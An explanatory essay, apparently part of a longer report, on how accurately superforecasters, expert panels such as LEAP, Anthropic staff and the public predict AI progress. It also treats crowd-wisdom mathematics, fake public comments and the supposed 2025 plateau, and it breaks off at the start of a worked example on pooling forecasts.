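AI forecasters seem unusually weak at predicting AI progress, so an outsider probably can't settle the argument about its pace by asking one. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, both human superforecasters and the best AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. The blog's example is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year.

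Forecasting researchers disagree about why so many forecasts of AI progress have missed since 2022. Some think the misses reflect a single large error. The same underlying progress affects most questions about AI, so even a good forecaster who misjudged it once would look wrong dozens of times. Others think the usual method fails for AI. Superforecasters normally start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which works badly when a technology keeps doing things for the first time. People who reasoned from a big idea, such as the steady gains from scaling, have done better.

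Superforecasters could soon be as reliable on AI as on anything else if the first group is right, but if the second is right, they will keep making the same mistake until they change their method. The 2025 survey gives some hope that people can correct the mistake, at least for benchmarks with a clear trend. For an AI forecaster, a different starting assumption doesn't seem to be enough to correct it. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that an AI asked to assume fast progress just raises all its estimates about AI, without working out what the assumption would imply for each question.

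## Surveys of experts, AI company staff and the public

Surveys can show how far professors, engineers and the public disagree about the pace of AI progress. They reach people who would never enter a forecasting contest, since contests mostly attract those who enjoy forecasting.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also reviewed the 2022 tournament, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. LEAP picks prominent experts whom policymakers might consult and surveys the same people repeatedly (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The 339 experts are 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. LEAP also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

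The public group is mostly made up of especially engaged participants from earlier studies. The institute weights their answers to match the US population. This can correct for differences such as age, but probably not for an unusual willingness to answer long surveys.

For most numerical questions, panellists give a median, the figure they think the result is equally likely to be above or below, and a lower and a higher figure to show how unsure they are. The institute awards prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules that, like the Brier score, reward honest forecasts.

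In the first three surveys, the public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. For example, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 10%. But the two groups' predictions overlap a great deal. Murphy and colleagues found that when one expert and one member of the public are chosen at random, the expert predicts faster progress in roughly 58 pairs out of 100, compared with the 50 expected by chance.

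The panel's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers. Of 408 comparisons between these groups, 32 showed statistically significant differences, and about 20 would be expected by chance. This is evidence against the common idea that economists are more sceptical than other experts. It is weak evidence about staff at the top AI companies, because only 20 of the panel's industry experts worked at one of the five that the institute counted as leading.

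The public doesn't always expect the slowest progress. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a separate survey in which AI experts and the public both leaned slightly more towards rapid progress than superforecasters did.

### FrontierMath and a hard coding test

In 2025, LEAP asked experts and members of the public to forecast the best AI score on FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3 by the end of 2030. The best model had scored 19% that April. The median expert expected 75%, and the median member of the public expected 50%.

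LEAP defines saturation as a score of 90% or more, and 23% of experts and 6% of the public had a median forecast at least that high. These figures are shares of people, not probabilities of saturation. An expert whose median forecast was 85% may have thought 90% quite likely but isn't counted in the 23%.

The best score had reached 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI therefore passed 90% more than four years before a deadline that about three quarters of the experts had expected it to miss. Epoch AI also declared Tier 4 saturated in September, but the LEAP question excludes that tier.

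The question has not formally resolved. LEAP's rules require a test on the April 2025 version of the problems if Epoch AI changes them. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If many of those errors were wrong answers in the marking scheme, a model that solved every original problem correctly would still lose marks. The official result could then be lower than 94% and understate the models' mathematical ability.

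The panel also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented on that post that the set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means solving five. When the panel made its forecasts, the best models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 may therefore have been a smaller step forward than a jump from one problem to five suggests.

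### When does a Millennium Prize Problem count as solved?

The panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts estimated a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The superforecasters and the public gave similar estimates.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In November, AI helped prove another, the Riemann hypothesis.

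Neither result settles the LEAP question yet. It resolves as yes only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which chose the problems, credibly reports a solution. If people found the solution with AI's help, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI-assisted part was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI.

The Clay Institute must wait at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and it took more than seven years in the only case so far. It could report a solution sooner, but if it reports none by the end of 2027, the question for that date resolves as no, and low forecasts will score well even though AI had already helped to solve two of the problems.

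Many panellists who gave low probabilities pointed to the two-year wait, so a low answer for 2027 didn't always mean low expectations of AI. Others doubted AI's ability, including one specialist who wrote that current AI didn't seem able to do this sort of creative mathematics at all.

Panellists who gave high probabilities often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Those who gave low probabilities mostly ignored or dismissed such company statements. The Navier–Stokes solution came about 20 months after his statement, from a different company. The insider's claim was a better guide to timing than the sceptics' forecasts, though one case can't show that such claims are generally reliable.

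### Why the early results look so bad

The panel may be more accurate than these misses suggest. A forecast for 2030 can be proved too low as soon as AI passes it, but it usually can't be proved too high until 2030 ends. For example, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from about 0.3% in late 2024. If that is far too high, nobody will know for certain for years. Until then, most of the long-range forecasts that events have already contradicted will be underestimates.

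Forecasts with short deadlines are a fairer test. Todd, a panel member, reports that most panellists expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. These forecasts were also too low, but by much less than the long-range forecasts about mathematics.

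### AGI in 2050, with conditions

LEAP ran its eighth survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. These dates depend on a demanding definition:

- The AI must be on sale and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
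- It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.
- More than half of LEAP's panellists must agree that it exists.

An AI that outperformed the best accountants, lawyers and programmers but not the best architects would not qualify. A survey respondent could therefore expect AI to take over most office work in the 2030s and still answer 2050.

The dates also apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. If it does, experts put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the medians for the two questions may come from different people.

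### Agreement about 2026, disagreement about the next step

The same survey asked about METR's time horizon at 80% success, the length of software task that a model completes four times out of five. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The last column below is a calculation from each group's own forecast for 2026:

| Group | Record expected by the end of 2026 | Year expected for eight hours | Year for eight hours if growth continued at the pace expected for 2026 |
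| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 2027 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 2027 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 2027 |

A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months is about 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months. Reaching eight hours requires another 1.2 doublings, which would take until autumn 2027 at the same pace. The experts' date of 2030 implies that the doubling time would suddenly lengthen to around three years, and the public's date of 2037 implies about seven years.

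Progress could slow that much, but it seems more likely that few people did this calculation. LEAP shows panellists past data with each question, which probably helped the groups agree about the next eight months. For the later date, they had to rely more on their general outlook, and the superforecasters stayed closest to the trend.

METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, while the survey was still open. That result almost reached the experts' forecast for the end of the year, which was more than seven months away.

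LEAP also repeated a question from its first survey, about how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. On its scale, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that repeated questions like this can help separate real changes of mind from noise. Most surveys can't do that, because different people answer each time. The question is about AI's effects, though, so the answers are only indirect evidence of what people think about the pace of progress.

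### The disputed scenario question

One of LEAP's first questions offered only slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that this is already a great deal of progress. Someone who expected AI to stall had no scenario to choose, and calling this one "slow" may have raised everyone's expectations.

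Connacher Murphy, one of LEAP's researchers, replied that the question asked which scenario matched best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some panellists had said that the slow scenario had already happened. The label "slow" looks reasonable for software but much less so for robots. In early 2026, the best models reached a 50% success rate on METR tasks that take people more than eight hours, though real freelance jobs may be harder. Bouchard notes that forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect the scenario's household robots until mid-2032.

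The institute also reported the answers incorrectly. It wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress, but the question had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. Bouchard points out that a candidate who is forecast to win 55% of the vote might have a 90% chance of winning. Similarly, an expert could be certain that moderate progress will be the most popular choice and still predict that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid".

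After the criticism, the institute corrected the report and its launch post. The team maintained that the error doesn't affect the main findings, according to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. That seems right for the forecasts about benchmarks, working hours and electricity, which panellists made directly. But because of the error, the original 23% can't be read as the chance that experts gave to rapid progress. That figure is also unrelated to the 23% of experts who expected FrontierMath to saturate.

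### How wording moves expert dates by decades

The surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, show how much a question's wording can matter. In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2047. The median was 2116 for the question of when every occupation would be fully automatable.

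An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. On that reading, the date for occupations can't be later than the date for tasks, yet it was 69 years later. Murphy thinks people can reasonably dispute that the two questions mean the same thing. Even so, few people who read that "AI researchers expect human-level AI in 2047" would guess that the same survey supports a date in the next century.

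Wording can have an even larger effect on estimates of small risks. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.

AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. The LEAP experts answered a similar question in August and September 2025. They put the chance at 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, which implies a 50% chance by around 2037.

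Two expert surveys less than a year apart therefore differ by about 17 years. Some of that gap may reflect progress in 2025, when AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. But LEAP asked different people, and it counted substantial help from AI as well as full solutions. Outsiders can't tell how much each difference contributed, so comparing headline dates from different surveys doesn't reliably show whether experts now expect faster progress. Both dates were far too late, since AI produced such results in 2026.

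### What Anthropic's staff expect

In August 2026, Anthropic compared its own staff with the public. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report that 91% of the staff who responded and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* gives further results, which show where the two groups part ways:

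| | Anthropic staff | US adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would | About 25% | About 25% |
| AI will carry out research on its own by 2027 | About 90% | 38% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of their own work that AI will be able to do by 2030 | 75% | 28% (workers only) |

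The groups roughly agree on how capable AI is but disagree on how fast it is progressing. Depending on the task, 19% to 40% of US adults thought AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of AI company staff.

Privileged access to the models could explain the pattern in the table, although TecnoAndroid argues that it would also make the groups disagree about what AI can do today. Someone who has watched several unreleased models arrive in succession has learned specifically about the pace of progress, and may judge today's models much as everyone else does. The pattern could also arise because AI companies tend to attract people who already expect fast progress.

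Experience with AI seems to explain part of the gap. The survey listed eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. Among Americans who had never used AI at work, 28% thought it would manage at least seven of them by 2030, compared with 56% of regular users and 96% of Anthropic's staff. But people who expect a lot from AI may be more willing to use it, so the figures don't show that using AI changed anyone's mind.

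The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults and weighted the results to represent the country, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. Anthropic's figures come from the 1,334 employees who answered an internal poll, so they represent one company rather than AI researchers in general. LEAP's experts, most of whom work outside Anthropic, expected much slower progress.

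Anthropic also gains if people believe these forecasts. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that it was a public company worth $1 trillion by late November. Its value depends heavily on what investors expect of future models. No single employee could have moved the share price by answering an internal poll, so deliberate exaggeration seems unlikely. It is harder to rule out that working there and owning shares makes people sincerely more optimistic.

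The answer about 2027 is the most useful because outsiders will soon be able to check whether the staff or the public were right. About nine in ten of the staff who responded, who work in the field, expect AI to be carrying out research on its own by the end of that year, while most of the public expect that it won't be.

Public expectations can also change quickly. In a September Morning Consult survey of 7,613 adults, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39% a month earlier. Chance alone would rarely produce a five-point rise in samples this large. News about AI and mathematics may have contributed, but the two surveys can't show why the share rose.

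### Whether AI is good is a different question

The best-known comparison of experts and the public is a 2025 report by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. It found that 56% of AI experts and 17% of the public had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, according to *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026). In that paper's own survey, the shares were lower, at 33% of people who work with AI and 10% of the public.

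These results are weak evidence of how fast people expect AI to improve. Suppose one person thinks AI will take over most office jobs by 2030 and dreads it, while another thinks chatbots are useless and clutter the internet. Both will tell a pollster that AI's impact will be bad, although they disagree about the pace of progress.

Some of the public's worries make sense only if AI becomes very capable. In a separate Anthropic survey, 64% of Americans worried that AI would cost people jobs, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent…*. Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, told the interviewer Wiblin that many people fear AI is fundamentally uncontrollable. Few people would have that fear if they expected AI progress to stall.

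In LEAP's eighth survey, 69.8% of superforecasters, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public forecast that AI would have a positive overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years. But where superforecasters and experts have differed on LEAP's questions about AI progress, superforecasters have usually expected less of it. Favourable views of AI are therefore not a good measure of how fast people expect it to progress.

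## When many public voices carry information and when they do not

Most of the opinions an outsider hears about AI come from people who chose to speak, not from a pollster's sample. When thousands of them say that the models have stalled, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Mathematically, a large group of mediocre judges can be extremely accurate, but only under strict conditions, and online commentary about AI breaks most of them.

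### The case for crowds

The French mathematician Condorcet published the first result of this kind in 1785. His jury theorem is about a group that answers a yes-or-no question by majority vote. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, it assumes that the voters are competent and independent. Each voter must be more likely to be right than wrong, and one voter's mistake must not make another's more likely. The chance that the majority is right then grows with the size of the group:

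| Number of voters | If each is right 55% of the time | If each is right 45% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

With 101 voters who are each slightly more accurate than a coin toss, the majority is right about 84% of the time. But if each voter is slightly less accurate than a coin toss, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

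A majority vote can be less accurate than the average voter, even among experts. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked art professionals to guess the prices of 20th-century works. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel got it right only 10% of the time. All of them presumably knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once for each voter.

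Many questions about AI have a number as the answer, such as the best score on a benchmark next June. For these, an exact identity connects the error of the average guess with the errors of the individuals:

(average guess − truth)² = average of (guess − truth)² − average of (guess − average guess)²

In words, the crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the guesses. Suppose that the true score turns out to be 60 and three people made these guesses:

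| | Guess | Squared error | Squared distance from the average guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 46 | 196 | 256 |
| Ben | 58 | 4 | 16 |
| Carla | 82 | 484 | 400 |
| Average | 62 | 228 | 224 |

The average guess is 62, so its squared error is 4, which is 228 minus 224. Ana guessed much too low and Carla much too high, and their errors mostly cancelled out.

A variance can't be negative, so the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members. The crowd doesn't always beat its best member, though. Ben's guess was just as close as the crowd's, but without a record of earlier guesses, nobody could have known to ask only him.

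### Why 10,000 opinions can be worth ten

Now suppose all three people have read the same pessimistic article and guess 36, 40 and 44. The average individual squared error is about 411, but the variance is only about 11, so the crowd's squared error is 400. Averaging hardly helps because everyone is wrong in the same direction.

Partly shared errors also make a crowd less useful. If n guesses are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, then the variance of their average error is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single guess. For m independent guesses, it would be 1/m times as large. Setting these equal gives the effective number of opinions:

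m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Number of opinions | Effective number if r = 0 | If r = 0.01 | If r = 0.1 | If r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 10 | 2.0 |

Even with a weak correlation of 0.1 between them, 10,000 opinions carry only about as much information as ten independent ones. The first ten are equivalent to about five independent opinions, and the other 9,990 add fewer than five more. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation, however large the crowd.

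The formula covers errors that vary from one question to another. A bias that everyone shares on every question is worse, because averaging doesn't reduce it. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) points out that even an infinitely large crowd would keep such a bias. The public's forecasts for FrontierMath on the LEAP panel were far too low, and asking a million more people like them would have made the average more precise but still far too low.

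Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that a crowd's competence and its independence are in fundamental tension. For example, people who follow METR's results probably know more about AI progress than people who don't, but if METR makes a mistake, its followers will all repeat it.

Adding weaker members can also make a group worse. In Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, a team of the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots gave the actual outcomes only about 89% as much probability as the professionals did. Wilson reports that teams of 30 or more bots did worse than the team of ten. Many bots probably run on the same few language models and make the same errors, so the weaker ones add more error than variety.

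Metaculus could pick out the best bots by their scores, but few people who post about AI have a scored track record. Readers therefore usually hear good and bad forecasters together, as if they were listening to all 274 bots instead of the best ones.

### What happens when people hear one another

People online read what others have written before giving their own opinion. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested how this affects a crowd in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked each group six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Everyone answered each question five times and earned money for getting close to the truth. For four questions, the students saw either the group's average or everyone's guesses before answering again, while for the other two they saw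 nothing about the others' answers.

When the students could see each other's guesses, their own moved closer together and they became more confident, but the groups did not become significantly more accurate. The correct answer also tended to fall nearer the edge of the group's range, or outside it, so someone who asked the group for advice could easily have mistaken its agreement for accuracy.

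The experiment also shows that the way of combining guesses matters. The true number of murders was 198. The median of the first guesses was 170, but their ordinary average was 838 because a few people guessed far too high. The median is therefore usually safer for quantities that people can misjudge by a factor of ten or more, such as METR's time horizons.

In a later experiment, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017, *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*) controlled whose answers each person could see. In decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of connections, the groups' estimates became more accurate after people saw one another's answers. In centralised networks, where a few people had far more influence than the rest, the estimates were as likely to get worse as to get better.

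Influence can help a decentralised group because people who are nearly right tend to be more confident and change their answers less. The others move towards them, and so does the group's average. In a centralised network, the average moves towards whoever is at the centre, whether or not that person is right.

Becker also argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement, and that its results are better than they seem. By the identity above, if the variance of the guesses falls and the crowd's error stays the same, the individuals must have become more accurate on average. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla compare notes and change their guesses to 58, 61 and 67. The average is still 62, so the crowd is no more accurate, but each of them is, and the average individual squared error has fallen from 228 to 18. A reanalysis of the Zurich data found that individual errors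 had fallen there too.

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, considers centralisation the network property that matters most for the wisdom of crowds. But Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that its effect depends on people's initial guesses. Decentralised groups did better when those guesses were spread fairly evenly around the middle, and centralised groups did better when a few were enormous. A few enormous guesses can ruin a simple average, but the person at the centre of a network probably didn't make one of them.

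On social media, a few accounts have a huge audience and most have almost none, so discussion resembles a centralised network. Its accuracy depends heavily on the few people at the centre, and a reader is better off checking their track records than counting the people who agree with them.

A centralised network can also make a rare opinion look common, an effect that *On the graph theory of majority illusions* studies. Suppose 1,000 people all follow the same five commentators, three of whom say that AI has stalled. If nobody else posts about it, each of the 1,000 sees a feed in which 60% of the voices say AI has stalled, although only three people have said it.

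### Finding an informed minority

The majority may be wrong even though some people in the crowd know the answer. Prelec and colleagues designed a method to find it. They ask people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, for example, and also what percentage of the others will say yes. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

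Most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania say yes, because it is the Pennsylvanian city they have heard of. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg and that most people will get it wrong. Suppose that 60% answer yes and expect 85% of people to do the same, while the other 40% answer no but expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction is then that 79% will say yes (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 70). Only 60% did, so "no", the correct answer, is surprisingly popular.

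Giving more weight to confident people doesn't solve this problem, because those who were wrong about Philadelphia were roughly as confident as those who were right. Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21.3% less often than the majority answer. Errors fell by 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge.

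A pollster could use this method to ask whether AI can now do a particular job. People who have used the newest agents may know that it can, and that most people haven't tried them. But the method only works if some respondents have seen the relevant evidence, so it couldn't reveal much about unreleased models. It also requires every respondent to predict the others' answers. People who post comments don't do this, so the method can't turn existing posts into a reliable poll.

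### How commentary differs from a survey

The most basic difference is that people choose whether to post, so a small minority of unhappy users can write most of the posts. People also copy one another, which makes the number of posts a poor guide to the number of independent observations. Lorenz and colleagues cite an experiment with an artificial music market, in which showing people the number of downloads could turn almost any average song into a hit. Likes and reposts may have the same effect on opinions about AI. *A normative theory of luck* warns that popularity can reinforce itself until it no longer reflects what people privately believe.

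Strong claims also tend to attract more attention than modest ones. The most useful thing many users could report is probably something like "the new model is slightly better at spreadsheets", but hardly anyone would share that. Writers who want an audience do better by claiming that AI is finished or that it will soon replace everyone.

Commentators may not be talking about the best models, either. Many people use free versions or tools their employer bought a year ago. As Futurism puts it in an article about the backlash against AI, the public lives with what current consumer tools can do. A complaint about such a tool can be accurate without being evidence about the newest models.

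A survey can't correct for opinions based on old tools, but it does include people who would never have posted. In an Economist/YouGov poll that Futurism cites, 70% of Americans said AI was "moving too fast". Some may have meant how quickly companies are introducing it, not how quickly the models are improving. Even so, someone who had read only posts about AI stalling probably wouldn't have predicted that result.

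### The forged comments on net neutrality

Some of the people who appear to comment don't exist. Outsiders can rarely tell how many, but investigators counted them in one American case. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission asked for the public's views on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking websites or charging more for faster access. It received more than 22 million comments, and the New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

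Both sides of the net neutrality debate had forgers. Broadband companies funded a campaign that produced about 8.5 million comments, most of them for repeal, while a single college student in California apparently submitted 7.7 million against it, about a third of the total, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. Those 7.7 million comments were perfectly correlated, so they amounted to one opinion.

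The industry's campaign used the names of real people. Tech Policy Press' *Fake net neutrality comment campaign a harbinger of automated disinformation to come* describes how marketing firms collected personal details by offering gift cards, "free cash" and an e-book of chicken recipes. One comment in favour of repeal was filed under the name of a man who had died seven years earlier, according to beSpacific's *Fake Comments*. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million, and that the attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. So the people who pay for a campaign may themselves believe that the support is real.

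Investigators needed tens of thousands of internal emails, along with bank records and invoices, to uncover all this, according to the Benton Institute's *New York Office of the Attorney General*. The findings came out in May 2021, more than three years after the commission voted for repeal. Someone reading comments about AI has no such records and usually wants an answer the same day.

The net neutrality case shows that millions of comments can come from very few people. We can't conclude from it that 80% of posts about AI are fake, because net neutrality was an unusually tempting target, with a government body about to make a decision worth a lot of money. But forging comments has become easier since then. In 2019, a Harvard student used GPT-2 to submit close to 1,000 comments to a government website, and today's models write far more convincingly.

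### The plateau of August 2025

The claim that AI has stopped improving can be tested when the critics name a date. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after more than two years of anticipation. Many users and commentators called it a disappointment, and some concluded that language models had reached a plateau. Measurements from before and after the release show whether they were right:

| Measure | o1, December 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | A later record |
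| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECI | 142.7 | 150.0 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |
| 50% time horizon | 40 minutes | 3 hours | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |

On Epoch AI's index, the leading models improved by about 11 points a year in the eight months before GPT-5 and about 15 points a year in the ten months after it. The time horizon doubled roughly every four months before the release and every three months after. These figures are too noisy to prove that progress sped up, but they rule out a plateau.

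Both measures lean heavily on programming and mathematics, so a critic could argue that other abilities had stalled. Forecasting is a useful check because it requires reading the news and weighing evidence on many subjects. Metaculus's team of top bots was far behind the professionals in spring 2025 and almost level with them by summer 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* tracks a bot that came 37th of 551 in the Metaculus Cup in summer 2025. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the Cup a year later.

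Better models were probably only part of the reason for the bots' progress. The 2026 winner is not directly comparable to the bot that came 37th, because by then developers had built more elaborate systems that combine several models and search for data. Metaculus's own simpler bots improved much less. Among entrants who answered most of the questions, one of these bots came 37th of 51 in summer 2025 and another came 33rd of 54 in spring 2026.

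The later results weren't available in August 2025, but there was already good evidence against a plateau. If the time horizon had kept doubling every seven months from o1's 40 minutes, it would have reached about an hour and a half by August. METR's original estimate for GPT-5, the model people called a disappointment, was 2 hours 17 minutes, which put it ahead of the long-run trend.

People may have been disappointed in GPT-5 because they had very high expectations and were comparing it with models that were only a few months old. It could fall short of their hopes even if progress hadn't slowed. Some criticism from that time was also probably accurate about what AI could do, such as de Neufville's view that models couldn't yet match the best human forecasters. It would have been a mistake, though, to conclude that they weren't catching up.

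One failed prediction doesn't show that commentators will be wrong next time. But widespread disappointment after a heavily promoted release is likely whether or not progress has stalled, so it should hardly change anyone's estimate of its pace. The same is true of excitement after a release that goes well.

### Share prices answer a different question

Investors seem to avoid many of these problems because they lose money when they are wrong and because a share price combines many people's views. But the fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 did not necessarily mean that investors thought the technology had stalled.

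A share price reflects the profits that investors expect from a company and how much they will pay for them now. It can fall because borrowing has become more expensive, data centres cost too much or competitors have cut their prices. If better models cut the price of AI work to a twentieth and customers bought ten times as much, AI companies' revenue would halve even though the technology had improved enormously.

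The fall in autumn 2026 is therefore evidence about returns on investment, and it doesn't contradict METR's findings about Anthropic's pace. A market could provide better evidence about the pace of progress if people traded on a specific result, such as the best ECI score next June.

### What the public knows that experts don't

Ordinary people sometimes know things that experts have missed. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied one such case among sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto their hills, and the government restricted the movement and sale of their sheep. Government scientists expected the problem to be over within about three weeks. They had relied on studies of clay soils, which hold on to caesium, but the hills had acid, peaty soils from which plants kept absorbing it. Some of the restrictions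 lasted until 2012.

The scientists also ignored what the farmers knew about sheep. In one experiment, the scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test whether spreading a mineral on the ground would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that hill sheep would lose condition if they couldn't roam, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment.

The farmers were worth listening to because they had spent years watching the same animals on the same land, but they needed the scientists' instruments to measure the caesium. People who use AI at work are in a similar position. A nurse may know that a model's tidy summary leaves out the detail that matters most on a ward, which no benchmark tests for, but the nurse can't judge from that how quickly the best models are improving.

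Large numbers of users are also good at finding rare failures. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one out of 100,000 conversations. An evaluator who runs 1,000 test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but a million users with one conversation each will see it about ten times.

According to Becker, when people estimate a number, a larger group converges on whatever bias its members share, but when they search for the solution to a problem, a larger group is more likely to find it. This helps explain why size matters when the public looks for failures, which is a kind of search. A single user who publishes a reproducible failure has shown that it exists, even if thousands of people have never seen it.

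The number of such reports is much less informative about the pace of progress. If a company halves its model's failure rate while use grows fourfold, users will see twice as many failures. People also give better models harder jobs, which produces new kinds of failure. An outsider would need to know how often the same failure occurs on the same kind of task, and usually only a test or the company's records can show that.

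The public has an authority on questions of value that doesn't depend on accuracy. Measurements can help predict how many jobs AI will be able to do by 2030, but they can't settle how many job losses would be acceptable in return for faster medical research, and engineers have no special expertise in that question. When 70% of Americans say that AI is moving too fast, a government may have good reason to act on their objection even if few of them could say how fast it is moving.

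## Combining measurements, experts and public opinion: a worked example

An outsider who has looked at benchmarks, experts and public opinion separately still has to turn them into one estimate. A formula can combine several people's probabilities for the same event, but the choice of formula sometimes changes the answer a lot.

### Two ways to pool forecasts

Suppose three forecasters put the chance that a company's next model will set a record on the ECI at 99%, 60% and 30%. Their average is 63%.

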